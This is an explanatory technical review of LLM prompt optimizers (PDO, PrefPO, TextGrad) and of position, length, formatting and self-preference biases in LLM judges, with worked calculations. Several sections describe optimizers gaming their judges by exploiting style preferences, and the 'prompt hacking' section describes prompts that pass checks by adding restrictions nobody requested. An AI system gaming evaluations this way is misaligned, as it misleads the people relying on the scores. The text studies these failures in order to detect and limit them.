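In the main experiment on the same 16 tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts and judged the duels. Wu and colleagues used the correct answers only for the final test. PDO's prompts had the highest average accuracy on 13 tasks, against SPO, two standard prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning or a plan, and no added prompt. On a task that involves tracking seven shuffled objects, PDO reached 64.1%, nearly ten percentage points more than the next best method. On a puzzle about who is lying, it led by eight points.

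Most of PDO's other wins were much smaller, so counting 13 wins out of 16 makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. On at least seven of those 13 tasks, PDO's lead over the next best method was smaller than the spread Wu and colleagues report for PDO's own results. On a formal fallacies task, for example, PDO scored 74.4% with a spread of 3.0 points, and using no prompt at all scored 73.9%. The averages come from ten runs, so they are steadier than a single run, but leads of half a point could easily be luck.

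PDO's pool also contained better prompts than the one the judge chose. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples only to pick the final prompt, accuracy on a geometry task rose from 59.8% to 71.2%. SPO had scored 65.0% on that task without labels. A team with a few labelled examples may therefore gain more by using them to choose among the final candidates than by running a longer search.

### Comparing outputs or grading them

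To test PDO's use of pairwise comparison, Wu and colleagues ran an experiment on four types of search question with two judge models. In each case, they picked a winner from the same pool of 50 prompts twice, once by duels and once by having the judge grade each output from 1 to 5. The winner of the duels scored higher on the test questions in seven of the eight cases.

The test score came from another LLM judge, which had the reference answers but used similar criteria. If both judges favor the same style, duels could look better than they are. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how style affects a judge by taking pairs of chatbot answers and making the one it had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it graded the answers separately.

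The two results are compatible. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges two answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well, separate grades tied 85–93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time. Because a pairwise judge almost always picks a winner, it can detect small improvements that separate grades miss, but it can also choose based on something irrelevant.

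Sometimes the judge's choice is mostly noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the same comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The two answers were deliberately close in quality, and the judges' grades for them differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of ten on average. This noise cancels out over many messages, so it is less of a problem for an optimizer than a consistent bias toward confident or wordy replies.

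### Checking the results with other judges and people

Llama-3.3-70B both guided the search on MS MARCO and graded the final answers, so PDO might have won by learning which answers Llama scores highly. To test this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO and had four other models grade the same stored answers to one type of question. PDO's lead was 0.18 points with Llama as the grader, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

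This makes it unlikely that Llama's preference for its own outputs explains the whole gap. But if the graders' errors were as correlated as the judges' errors Kohli measured, five graders would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The correlation may be different here, particularly since these graders could see reference answers.

Wu and colleagues also picked 20 examples on which Llama had given PDO's and SPO's answers different scores, and showed the pairs to ten graduate students without saying which method had produced which answer. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This is encouraging, but 20 examples are few, and the selection leaves out cases in which Llama gave both answers the same score but people might have preferred one. The comparison also tested the grader that had the reference answers, not the judge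 that chose the prompts without them.

### How judge accuracy limits the search

On BIG-Bench Hard, the judge decides which answer is correct when the two answers differ, and compares the reasoning when they are the same. Verdicts based on reasoning are noisier, and Wu and colleagues found that it often helped to give them less weight by counting 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser.

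When the answers differed on the geometry task, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, not much better than chance, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 87% of the time. On two other tasks, Llama reached 89% and 85%. Its low accuracy on geometry fits the poor results on that task, where Llama also failed to rank the best prompt first in a fixed pool.

Some arithmetic shows how much this costs. Suppose the better of two prompts truly wins 70% of duels and the judge makes errors at random. Then

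reported win rate = 0.5 + (true win rate − 0.5) × (2 × judge accuracy − 1).

The last factor shrinks the true difference, as Youden's J does for pass/fail verdicts. The better prompt appears to win 53.6% of duels with Llama's accuracy of 59%, and 64.8% with Claude's 87%. Its lead over an even split is therefore 3.6 points with Llama and 14.8 with Claude.

The number of duels needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so Llama needs about (14.8 / 3.6)² ≈ 17 times as many duels as Claude. For the lead to reach twice its standard error, Llama needs roughly 770 duels and Claude needs 46. A whole PDO run on these tasks has 750 duels for 20 prompts and their variants, so with Llama a single pair would take all of them.

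A stronger judge can therefore be cheaper overall even if each call costs ten times as much. Wu and colleagues recommend using an expensive model as the judge during the search and a cheap one to run the finished prompt. The company pays for the judge only during optimization, but for the task model with every customer message.

### Errors that lean one way

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors favour both prompts equally. When they don't, more duels can make the result worse.

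Suppose prompt A gives the better reply on 60% of messages, but prompt B tells the task model to sound confident, and the judge likes confident replies. When A's draft is better, the judge picks it only 70% of the time. When B's draft is better, the judge picks it 95% of the time. A's reported win rate is then

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.44.

The judge favors B, even though A is the better prompt. A has about a 27% chance of being ahead by luck after 25 duels, but less than a one in a thousand chance after 750. The extra duels therefore only make PDO more likely to choose the worse prompt.

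Such errors are more likely in prompt optimization than in ordinary comparisons between models, because a single line in a prompt can change the style of every reply. If B leads the pool after round 10, PDO mutates it to create new prompts, many of which will keep the instruction to sound confident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO can favour the judge's preferred styles over real improvements.

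Showing the two outputs in random order cancels a judge's preference for the first or second position on average, but it doesn't cancel a preference for a confident tone, because prompt B's replies sound confident in either position. A judge from another company helps only if it doesn't share that preference. The company running the duels can check by having its staff judge some of the duels between the last few prompts without seeing which prompt wrote which draft. In this example, the staff would prefer A's draft in about 60 of 100 duels, while the judge would prefer it in about 44.

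## Optimizing from written criteria: PrefPO

PrefPO, a prompt optimizer from the company Distyl AI, has its judge explain why one output is better, whereas PDO's judge only picks the better one. PrefPO then uses the explanation to rewrite prompts. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) designed it to work from a starting prompt and written criteria, such as "fewer than 200 words". They also measured how long and repetitive optimized prompts become, and how often these prompts meet the criteria by adding restrictions that nobody asked for.

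### The algorithm

PrefPO keeps a pool of prompts. If the developer supplies only one, a language model writes a variant so that there are two to compare. PrefPO then repeats five steps, 15 times in the main experiments:

1. Draw two prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run the task model under both.
3. Give the outputs and the criteria to the judge, which Singhal and colleagues call the discriminator. It returns its preference and written feedback on what the losing outputs lack.
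4. Give the losing prompt and the feedback to a rewriting model, which returns an improved prompt.
5. Add the new prompt to the pool and keep both old ones.

After the last round, a separate step selects the final prompt.

Suppose the shop wants replies that answer every question and state the deadline for returns. Prompt A's drafts answer every question but omit the deadline, while prompt B's drafts state the deadline but skip some questions. The judge prefers A and explains that B's drafts left questions unanswered. The rewriting model then revises B by adding an instruction to answer every question. The revised prompt may meet both criteria, which neither A nor B did.

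### Hidden prompts and rewritten losers

The judge never sees the prompts, so it has to assess what they produce. If it saw a prompt that says "check every promise against shop policy", it might give credit for the instruction even if the drafts still contained invented refunds.

This also means the judge can't detect when a prompt changes the task. In the instruction-following experiment below, it received two outputs and the criteria, but not the original request. The only safeguard was an instruction to the rewriting model to keep the core task the same.

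Distyl AI's announcement, *PrefPO* (2026), explains that the method rewrites the losing prompt because the winner can serve as a reference for improving it, while the winner has no such reference. The rewriting model is given both sets of outputs and the feedback, but not the winning prompt. By contrast, PDO mutates its top prompts, and *Feedback Descent* (2025) tries to improve the best version so far. Building on the leading prompt can carry a bad instruction from one leader to the next. Singhal and colleagues suspect that rewriting losers slows the buildup of bad instructions, but they didn't test this separately.

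PrefPO keeps losing prompts in its pool and can draw them again later, which limits the damage from a wrong verdict. SPO discards the loser permanently. According to the documentation for Distyl AI's *PrefPO* code, replacing the loser with its rewrite worked much less well than adding the rewrite to the pool.

But 15 comparisons are too few to rank the final pool of 17 prompts, since each prompt takes part in fewer than two on average. Singhal and colleagues tried always comparing the two prompts with the highest Elo ratings (the system used in chess), but this did no better than drawing prompts at random. PrefPO therefore needs another score to choose the final prompt.

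### Nine reasoning tasks

The experiments mainly compare PrefPO with *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a method modelled on how neural networks learn. TextGrad works on a single prompt. One language model call criticizes an output, a second turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. The "gradient" is this written advice, which takes the place of the numerical gradients used to adjust a network. In their own prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used correct answers both to produce feedback and to decide whether to keep each revision.

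Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as both judge and rewriting model. The judge read the answers to 50 questions under each prompt in a single call. In the labelled runs it also saw the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs:

| Task | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 97.8% | 97.1% |
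| Causal judgment | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Logical deduction | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Sports understanding | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Formal fallacies | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| Translation errors | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Movie recommendation | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 91.5% | 80.7% |
| Disambiguation | 81.8% | 67.7% |

Removing the labels made almost no difference on the first six tasks but lowered scores by 8 to 14 percentage points on the last three. Across all nine tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% with labels and 83.9% without, while TextGrad averaged 85.0% with labels.

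The results may be close because optimizers mostly teach general habits, such as reasoning step by step. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant loss of accuracy when TextGrad-style optimizers received deliberately wrong answers on three sets of questions. The tests could reliably detect only large losses, so wrong answers may still reduce accuracy somewhat.

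In one PrefPO run, a mistake by the model giving feedback raised accuracy. The task was a puzzle about who is lying, in which "unknown" is occasionally the right answer. The feedback model marked a correct "unknown" as an error, and the resulting prompt told the task model that such puzzles always have definite answers. This helped because the task model had been answering "unknown" too often.

General habits aren't enough when the judge has to know which answer is right. The disambiguation task asks whom a pronoun refers to, or whether the reference is ambiguous. With 50 labelled examples, PrefPO's judge picked the more accurate prompt 90% of the time, and a rewrite raised accuracy by 10.7 points on average. Without labels, the judge was right only 45% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Giving the judge more unlabelled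 examples didn't help.

### 148 hard instructions

The other experiment used tasks whose criteria a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues collected about 500 prompts for *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), with instructions such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts and called the set IFEval-Hard. Each prompt is a complete task, so PrefPO and TextGrad optimized each one separately.

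A prompt counted as a success if all 20 of its outputs passed every check. TextGrad succeeded on 125 of the 148 tasks (84.5%) and PrefPO on 122 (82.4%). Each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better. Both percentages may also be somewhat high, because a prompt that works 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

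PrefPO's judge did much better here than on disambiguation. It picked the better prompt 82% of the time, and rewrites raised the pass rate by 13.6 points on average. Checking whether a text contains a keyword is much easier than resolving an ambiguous pronoun.

Upgrading the rewriting model helped more than upgrading the judge. With GPT-4o in both roles, PrefPO succeeded on 68.2% of tasks. Upgrading only the judge to GPT-5 raised this to 74.3%, and upgrading only the rewriting model raised it to 79.7%. In PDO, by contrast, the judge's accuracy limits the whole search. The difference is probably that PrefPO's judge only guides the rewriting, while a more reliable check picks the final prompt.

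### What "label-free" covers

In both experiments, PrefPO could search without labels, but it didn't choose the final prompt by the judge's verdicts.

On the reasoning tasks, Singhal and colleagues selected the prompt with the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set, which had 100 examples for eight of the tasks and about 68 for the ninth. The runs "without labels" hid the answers to 50 examples from the judge, but still used more labelled examples than that to select the prompt.

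Selection can make a large difference. If the true accuracies of 17 prompts average 70% with a standard deviation of five points, choosing the prompt that scores best on 100 labelled examples gains six or seven points on average over choosing at random. Selection probably helps explain why the unlabelled disambiguation runs still reached 67.7%, although most of their rewrites didn't improve on the prompts they started from.

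On IFEval-Hard, choosing the final prompt required no human labels, only a program that could check every criterion. PrefPO took the first prompt whose 20 outputs all passed, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did. Distyl AI's announcement describes the quality judgments on this benchmark as "entirely LLM-determined", which is true of the search but not of the final selection. TextGrad used the same selection method, so the comparison is fair.

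The shop can't write a program that checks whether a reply is accurate or polite. Distyl AI lets developers use an LLM judge for the final score instead, which would make the whole process label-free, but the paper's experiments don't test this set-up. Most of the judge calls would then come in the last step, since grading 17 prompts on 200 messages takes 3,400 calls, compared with 15 for the search.

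### Longer and more repetitive prompts

Optimizers tend to make prompts longer because they respond to each failure by adding a rule. On IFEval-Hard, Singhal and colleagues compared each optimized prompt's length with the original's and measured the increase in repeated three-word sequences. They also tested PrefPO-Minimal, which tells the rewriting model to make only minimal changes.

| | Tasks passed | Length relative to original | Increase in repetition | Flagged for hacking |
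|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompts** | – | 1 | – | 12.8% |
| **TextGrad** | 84.5% | 14.7 | 11.7 points | 85.8% |
| **PrefPO** | 82.4% | 4.7 | 4.4 points | 37.2% |
| **PrefPO-Minimal** | 75.7% | 2.2 | 1.2 points | 31% |

One task asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a set phrase as the last line. PrefPO's prompt and TextGrad's both passed every time, but PrefPO's had 350 characters and TextGrad's had 4,002. TextGrad's prompt banned apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, and told the task model to check that the character code of the final question mark was 63. A developer who later wanted to change the poem's style would have to work out which of these rules mattered.

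Extra length often brings no benefit. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts kept growing on two of three tasks after performance had levelled off. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares GEPA, another widely used optimizer, with a method that groups all the errors before revising the prompt and tries merging or removing rules. On seven benchmarks, this method's prompts were about half as long as GEPA's and averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for GEPA's.

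But a short prompt isn't necessarily faithful. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect. For example, changing "under 200 words" to "under 150 words" changes the requirement without making the prompt longer.

### Prompt hacking

Singhal and colleagues call it prompt hacking when a prompt adds unnecessary restrictions to make outputs more likely to pass. In one task, the user wanted at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. The higher number leaves room for the model to miscount, but it also rules out a 55-sentence answer that the user would have accepted. PrefPO-Minimal reached the same 100% pass rate on this task without changing the 50-sentence minimum.

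In such cases the check is correct, because the outputs do have at least 50 sentences, but the criteria leave out other things the user cares about. If the shop's only criterion were "under 120 words", an optimizer might set a limit of 40 words. Every draft would pass, but a customer with three questions might get an answer to only one. PrefPO's judge wouldn't penalize this, since it is given neither the prompt nor a criterion about completeness.

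To measure hacking, Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each prompt and its criteria and asked whether the prompt restricted the format or structure more than the criteria required. They took the majority of three verdicts. GPT-4.1 flagged 127 of TextGrad's 148 prompts and 55 of PrefPO's, but also 19 of the original, unoptimized prompts. One of these asked for startup ideas for developing regions and for a response in English. GPT-4.1 flagged it because the criteria didn't mention language.

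The false alarms make the absolute rates hard to interpret. They could also distort the comparison between the two methods, because a longer prompt gives the judge more lines to object to. Suppose that false alarms arise at a constant rate per unit of text, and that a text as long as an original prompt has a 12.8% chance of a flag. A prompt *L* times as long then has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.128)^L.

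This comes to 87% at TextGrad's average length and 47% at PrefPO's, compared with actual rates of 86% and 37%. The calculation is crude, because prompts vary widely in length and the averages include intermediate prompts. It also doesn't show that the flags are wrong, since a longer prompt has more room for real hacks. But it means PrefPO's lower rate could come largely from its shorter prompts, rather than from the pairwise comparisons that Singhal and colleagues suggest.

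No human checked the hacking verdicts, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The three verdicts were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but the model could have made the same mistake each time. Sixteen Distyl AI researchers and engineers did rate how readable, well specified and maintainable the prompts were for ten of the tasks, without knowing which method had produced them. They gave PrefPO's prompts 3.5 points out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings correlated weakly with the LLM judge's ratings of the same qualities (0.36).

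Two or three people could build a small calibration set by labeling about 100 prompts from TextGrad, PrefPO and the original set, without knowing the source of each. Comparing their labels with GPT-4.1's on prompts of similar length would show whether the judge is detecting hacking or just responding to length.

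## Position, length, formatting and self-preference in judge models

GPT-4.1's verdicts on prompt hacking may have depended partly on how long the prompts were. Other judges' verdicts can also change with the order of two drafts, the length or formatting of a draft, or whether the judge model wrote it. Some of these biases harm a prompt search more than others.

Like other judge errors, a bias cancels out in a comparison if it raises every prompt's score by the same amount. But if the judge overrates drafts with headings, a prompt that includes "use headings" will get an inflated score relative to the others, and the optimizer will tend to keep that instruction.

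Two 2026 audits measured such biases and reached different conclusions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers built to isolate one bias at a time. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges, including the same five, on ordinary chatbot answers.

### Position

Soumik showed each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and computed

position bias = share of verdicts for the first answer − share for the second.

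Soumik calls position bias negligible because none of the five judges scored above 0.04. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 1, and one that always calls a tie would score 0.

Norman and colleagues showed judges 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, each in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in both audits, scored 0.125. If we ignore ties, that would be 0.25 on Soumik's scale, the difference between a 62.5% win rate for one position and 37.5% for the other.

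The disagreement probably arises because identical answers make an easy test. A judge can detect that they match and declare a tie, but order matters more when it has to choose between different answers of similar quality. Soumik's results on 400 ordinary MT-Bench comparisons support this. GPT-4o called a tie in 4% of them when it judged each pair once. The share rose to 21% when Soumik ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

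A low average position bias can also hide verdict changes in opposite directions, which cancel out. The flip rate, the share of comparisons where the verdict changes with the order of the answers, includes changes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a position bias of only 0.008, but Norman and colleagues found that it flipped on 7% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 15% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 8% in MT-Bench and 25% in JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and stronger model, stayed below 4% on both.

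A prompt's wording can't affect where its drafts appear, so an optimizer can't exploit position bias unless the software always puts some prompts' drafts in the same position. Suppose the current best prompt's draft always comes first and the judge's preference for the first answer is as strong as it could be given Flash's figure. The current prompt would then win 62.5% of verdicts against an equally good prompt.

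Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average and requires no extra calls. Judging each pair in both orders also shows how often the verdict flips, but as with repeated grades, the extra calls are usually more useful on new messages.

### Length

To measure length preference, Soumik took 50 answers and had a model write padded versions that added elaboration but no new facts. The shorter versions averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The bias is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one:

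| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama's score means that it chose the longer version 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter version only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges can recognize useful detail, but at least two also reward padding.

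Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length across the MT-Bench comparisons. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges (0.0011 for Llama), and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. They caution that they used only one judging prompt. They also switched off or limited most models' built-in reasoning, which could have affected the result.

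The two measures capture different things. In ordinary pairs, one answer is often clearly better, so a judge that would use padding to break ties may rarely need to. But this doesn't fully explain correlations so close to zero. Longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. The calculation may have pooled both presentation orders without reversing the length difference, which would cancel any preference for longer answers.

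Soumik's measure is more relevant to prompt optimization, because an instruction such as "explain in detail" can lengthen every draft without adding anything useful. Late in a search, when the remaining prompts are similar in quality, padding could decide many comparisons. The company can limit this by having its software reject drafts over a maximum length. It can also check whether winning prompts keep getting wordier within that limit.

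### Formatting

The largest bias in Soumik's audit was a preference for markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of 50 pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The preference was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

People may find markdown easier to read too, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would have the markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The sample is tiny and one of the two raters ran the study, but the margin of error can't explain the gaps for Claude and the Gemini models. Soumik excluded a third rater, who chose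 "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, that rater's votes split 14 for markdown and 16 for prose.

The preference for markdown also depends on the topic. Claude always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but showed no overall preference in creative writing. Its preference in support replies could be anywhere between the two, so the company would have to test its own drafts.

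This bias is dangerous in a prompt search because a few words can trigger it in every draft. Suppose the company compares a prompt for plain replies with one that asks for headings and bullet points. The plain reply is clearly better on 30% of messages, the formatted one on 10%, and they are equally good on the other 60%. A fair judge would give the plain prompt a win rate of 60%, counting half of the equal cases. A judge with a markdown preference of 0.68 and no ties picks the formatted reply in 84% of the equal cases, so the plain prompt's win rate becomes

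0.30 + 0.60 × 0.16 ≈ 0.40.

The optimizer would choose the worse prompt. If the company sends plain-text email, its customers would also see stray asterisks and number signs.

Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but did not test either method. Software can remove markdown reliably, so the first option seems safer. Formatting could then no longer affect the score, so the company would have to decide separately how its replies should look.

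### Order swapping, reasoning and rubrics

Soumik tested other ways to make judges more reliable. With order swapping, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts become a tie. With the reasoning prompt, the judge analyzes the pair step by step before giving a verdict. With the rubric prompt, it gives scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, along with a separate verdict. The combined version uses reasoning and the rubric, and runs in both orders.

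The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one on the 400 MT-Bench comparisons:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapping | Reasoning | Rubric | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
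| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |

Five of the 20 changes were statistically significant before adjusting for the number of comparisons: the combined method with Flash, Claude and Llama; reasoning with Claude; and order swapping with Flash. After a standard adjustment, three gains remained significant in Soumik's regression, those from the combined method with Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points) and from reasoning with Claude (7.3 points). In a simpler paired test of the same verdicts, only the two gains from the combined method remained significant.

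Order swapping and the combined method need two calls per comparison, while reasoning and rubrics need one call with a longer response from the judge. Soumik gives a cost of about $0.001 per comparison for the combined method with Flash and $0.015 with Claude, so 4,000 comparisons would cost about $4 with Flash or $60 with Claude.

Some of these gains come from agreeing with people on ties. People called a tie in 24% of comparisons, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude did so only 3–4% of the time. The combined method raised Flash's tie rate to 16%. LLMBar is a set of deliberately tricky comparisons in which one answer is clearly better, so extra ties can only lower agreement. Order swapping lowered agreement there for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. Reasoning did better on this set, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

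The loss on LLMBar is not a reason to avoid order swapping in a prompt search. If a tie counts as half a win for each prompt, scoring two conflicting verdicts as a tie gives the same win rate as averaging them.

A larger problem is that a correction can improve agreement without reducing the bias. Reasoning lowered the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 with Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the combined method left it at 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini. The combined method also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, which went from −0.04 to +0.28. Fifty pairs are too few to trust each change individually, but the results don't suggest that the combined method helps with padding.

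Flash with the combined method agreed with people most often, but it had a length preference of +0.36. A team that chose this judge for its agreement could end up with an optimizer that rewards wordy prompts.

### When a preference for one's own answers is deserved

Self-preference means that a judge model picks its own answers more often than their quality justifies. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may have this bias, or its answers may be better.

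Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate quality with "gold" judgments, which combine the verdicts of three models that don't take part in the comparison. Their measure is

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for those answers.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Llama as the judge gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so without the gold judgments, Qwen's higher figure would have looked like mild self-preference. The gold judgments are also imperfect, matching human choices 74% of the time on 100 pairs of answers.

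Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for one with 14 billion. However, a judge can get a high score by guessing, because its own answers win half the time if it chooses at random. When a tiny model competes with one of 70 billion parameters, its gold win rate may be only 8%, so random choices would give it a DBG score of 42 points (50 minus 8) without any self-preference.

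Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, remove this effect with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong or worse than a competing answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and ask again. The measure is

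excess = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for another model's losing answer.

If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance and another model's wrong answer 45%, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference. The remaining 45% suggests that the judge can't tell which answer is right, perhaps because it couldn't solve the problem itself.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured. The individual results varied widely, and about half remained statistically significant. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65%, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. With news summaries, GPT-4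 favoured other models' losing summaries over its own by 18 points.

Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference under this test, whereas Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. The tests' designs can explain the difference. The DBG score covers all answers and rises when a weak judge guesses, while the baseline subtracts the effect of guessing and covers only cases where the judge should have voted against itself. A large model may therefore be more accurate overall and still favour its own mistakes.

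*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers from 20 other models, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points out of ten. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. The result ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to choose other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

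This subtraction corrects for judges that contradict themselves when the order of the answers changes, but not for judges' style preferences. Those preferences average out in the comparison pairs, which include each answer both as the target and as its rival, so the subtraction doesn't remove them. A judge that likes bullet points and uses many of them would get a positive score even if it didn't recognize its own work. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of the most affected judges by 31.5% on average by having them choose the better answer on each of five qualities and taking the majority.

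### Rubrics and authorship labels

Clear yes/no criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges assess outputs against criteria that a program could also check. For each judge, they calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

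On an instruction-following benchmark, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but few were clearly above it. On programming problems, most were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed a failed solution from an unrelated model, so even a modest error rate on its own failed solutions would produce a large ratio.

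A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Grouping may not fully solve the problem, because other models sometimes fail on problems that GPT-5 can solve, while GPT-5's failures are all on problems it got wrong. The Evaluator Quality Baseline avoids this by comparing two failures on the same question.

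In the instruction-following tests, self-preference was considerably weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparison. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced it further but didn't remove it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points higher out of 100 than its scoring of other models would predict. The reference for that benchmark was a majority vote of five models, so this figure is less certain than the results checked by a program.

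Telling a judge who wrote an answer has a separate effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then graded the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average grades. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades.

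They then labelled selections as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label produced grades 0.43 points higher on average than the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave higher grades to selections labelled as their own. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

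A judge prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the draft. It would also be sensible to omit labels such as "current version" and "improved version", although Chae and colleagues didn't test them.

### Self-preference in a prompt search

In a prompt search, one task model usually writes the drafts for all candidate prompts. If the same model is the judge, self-preference raises every prompt's scores by roughly the same amount, so it should matter less than when comparing models. It matters more when the search also compares task models, or compares drafts with replies written by staff.

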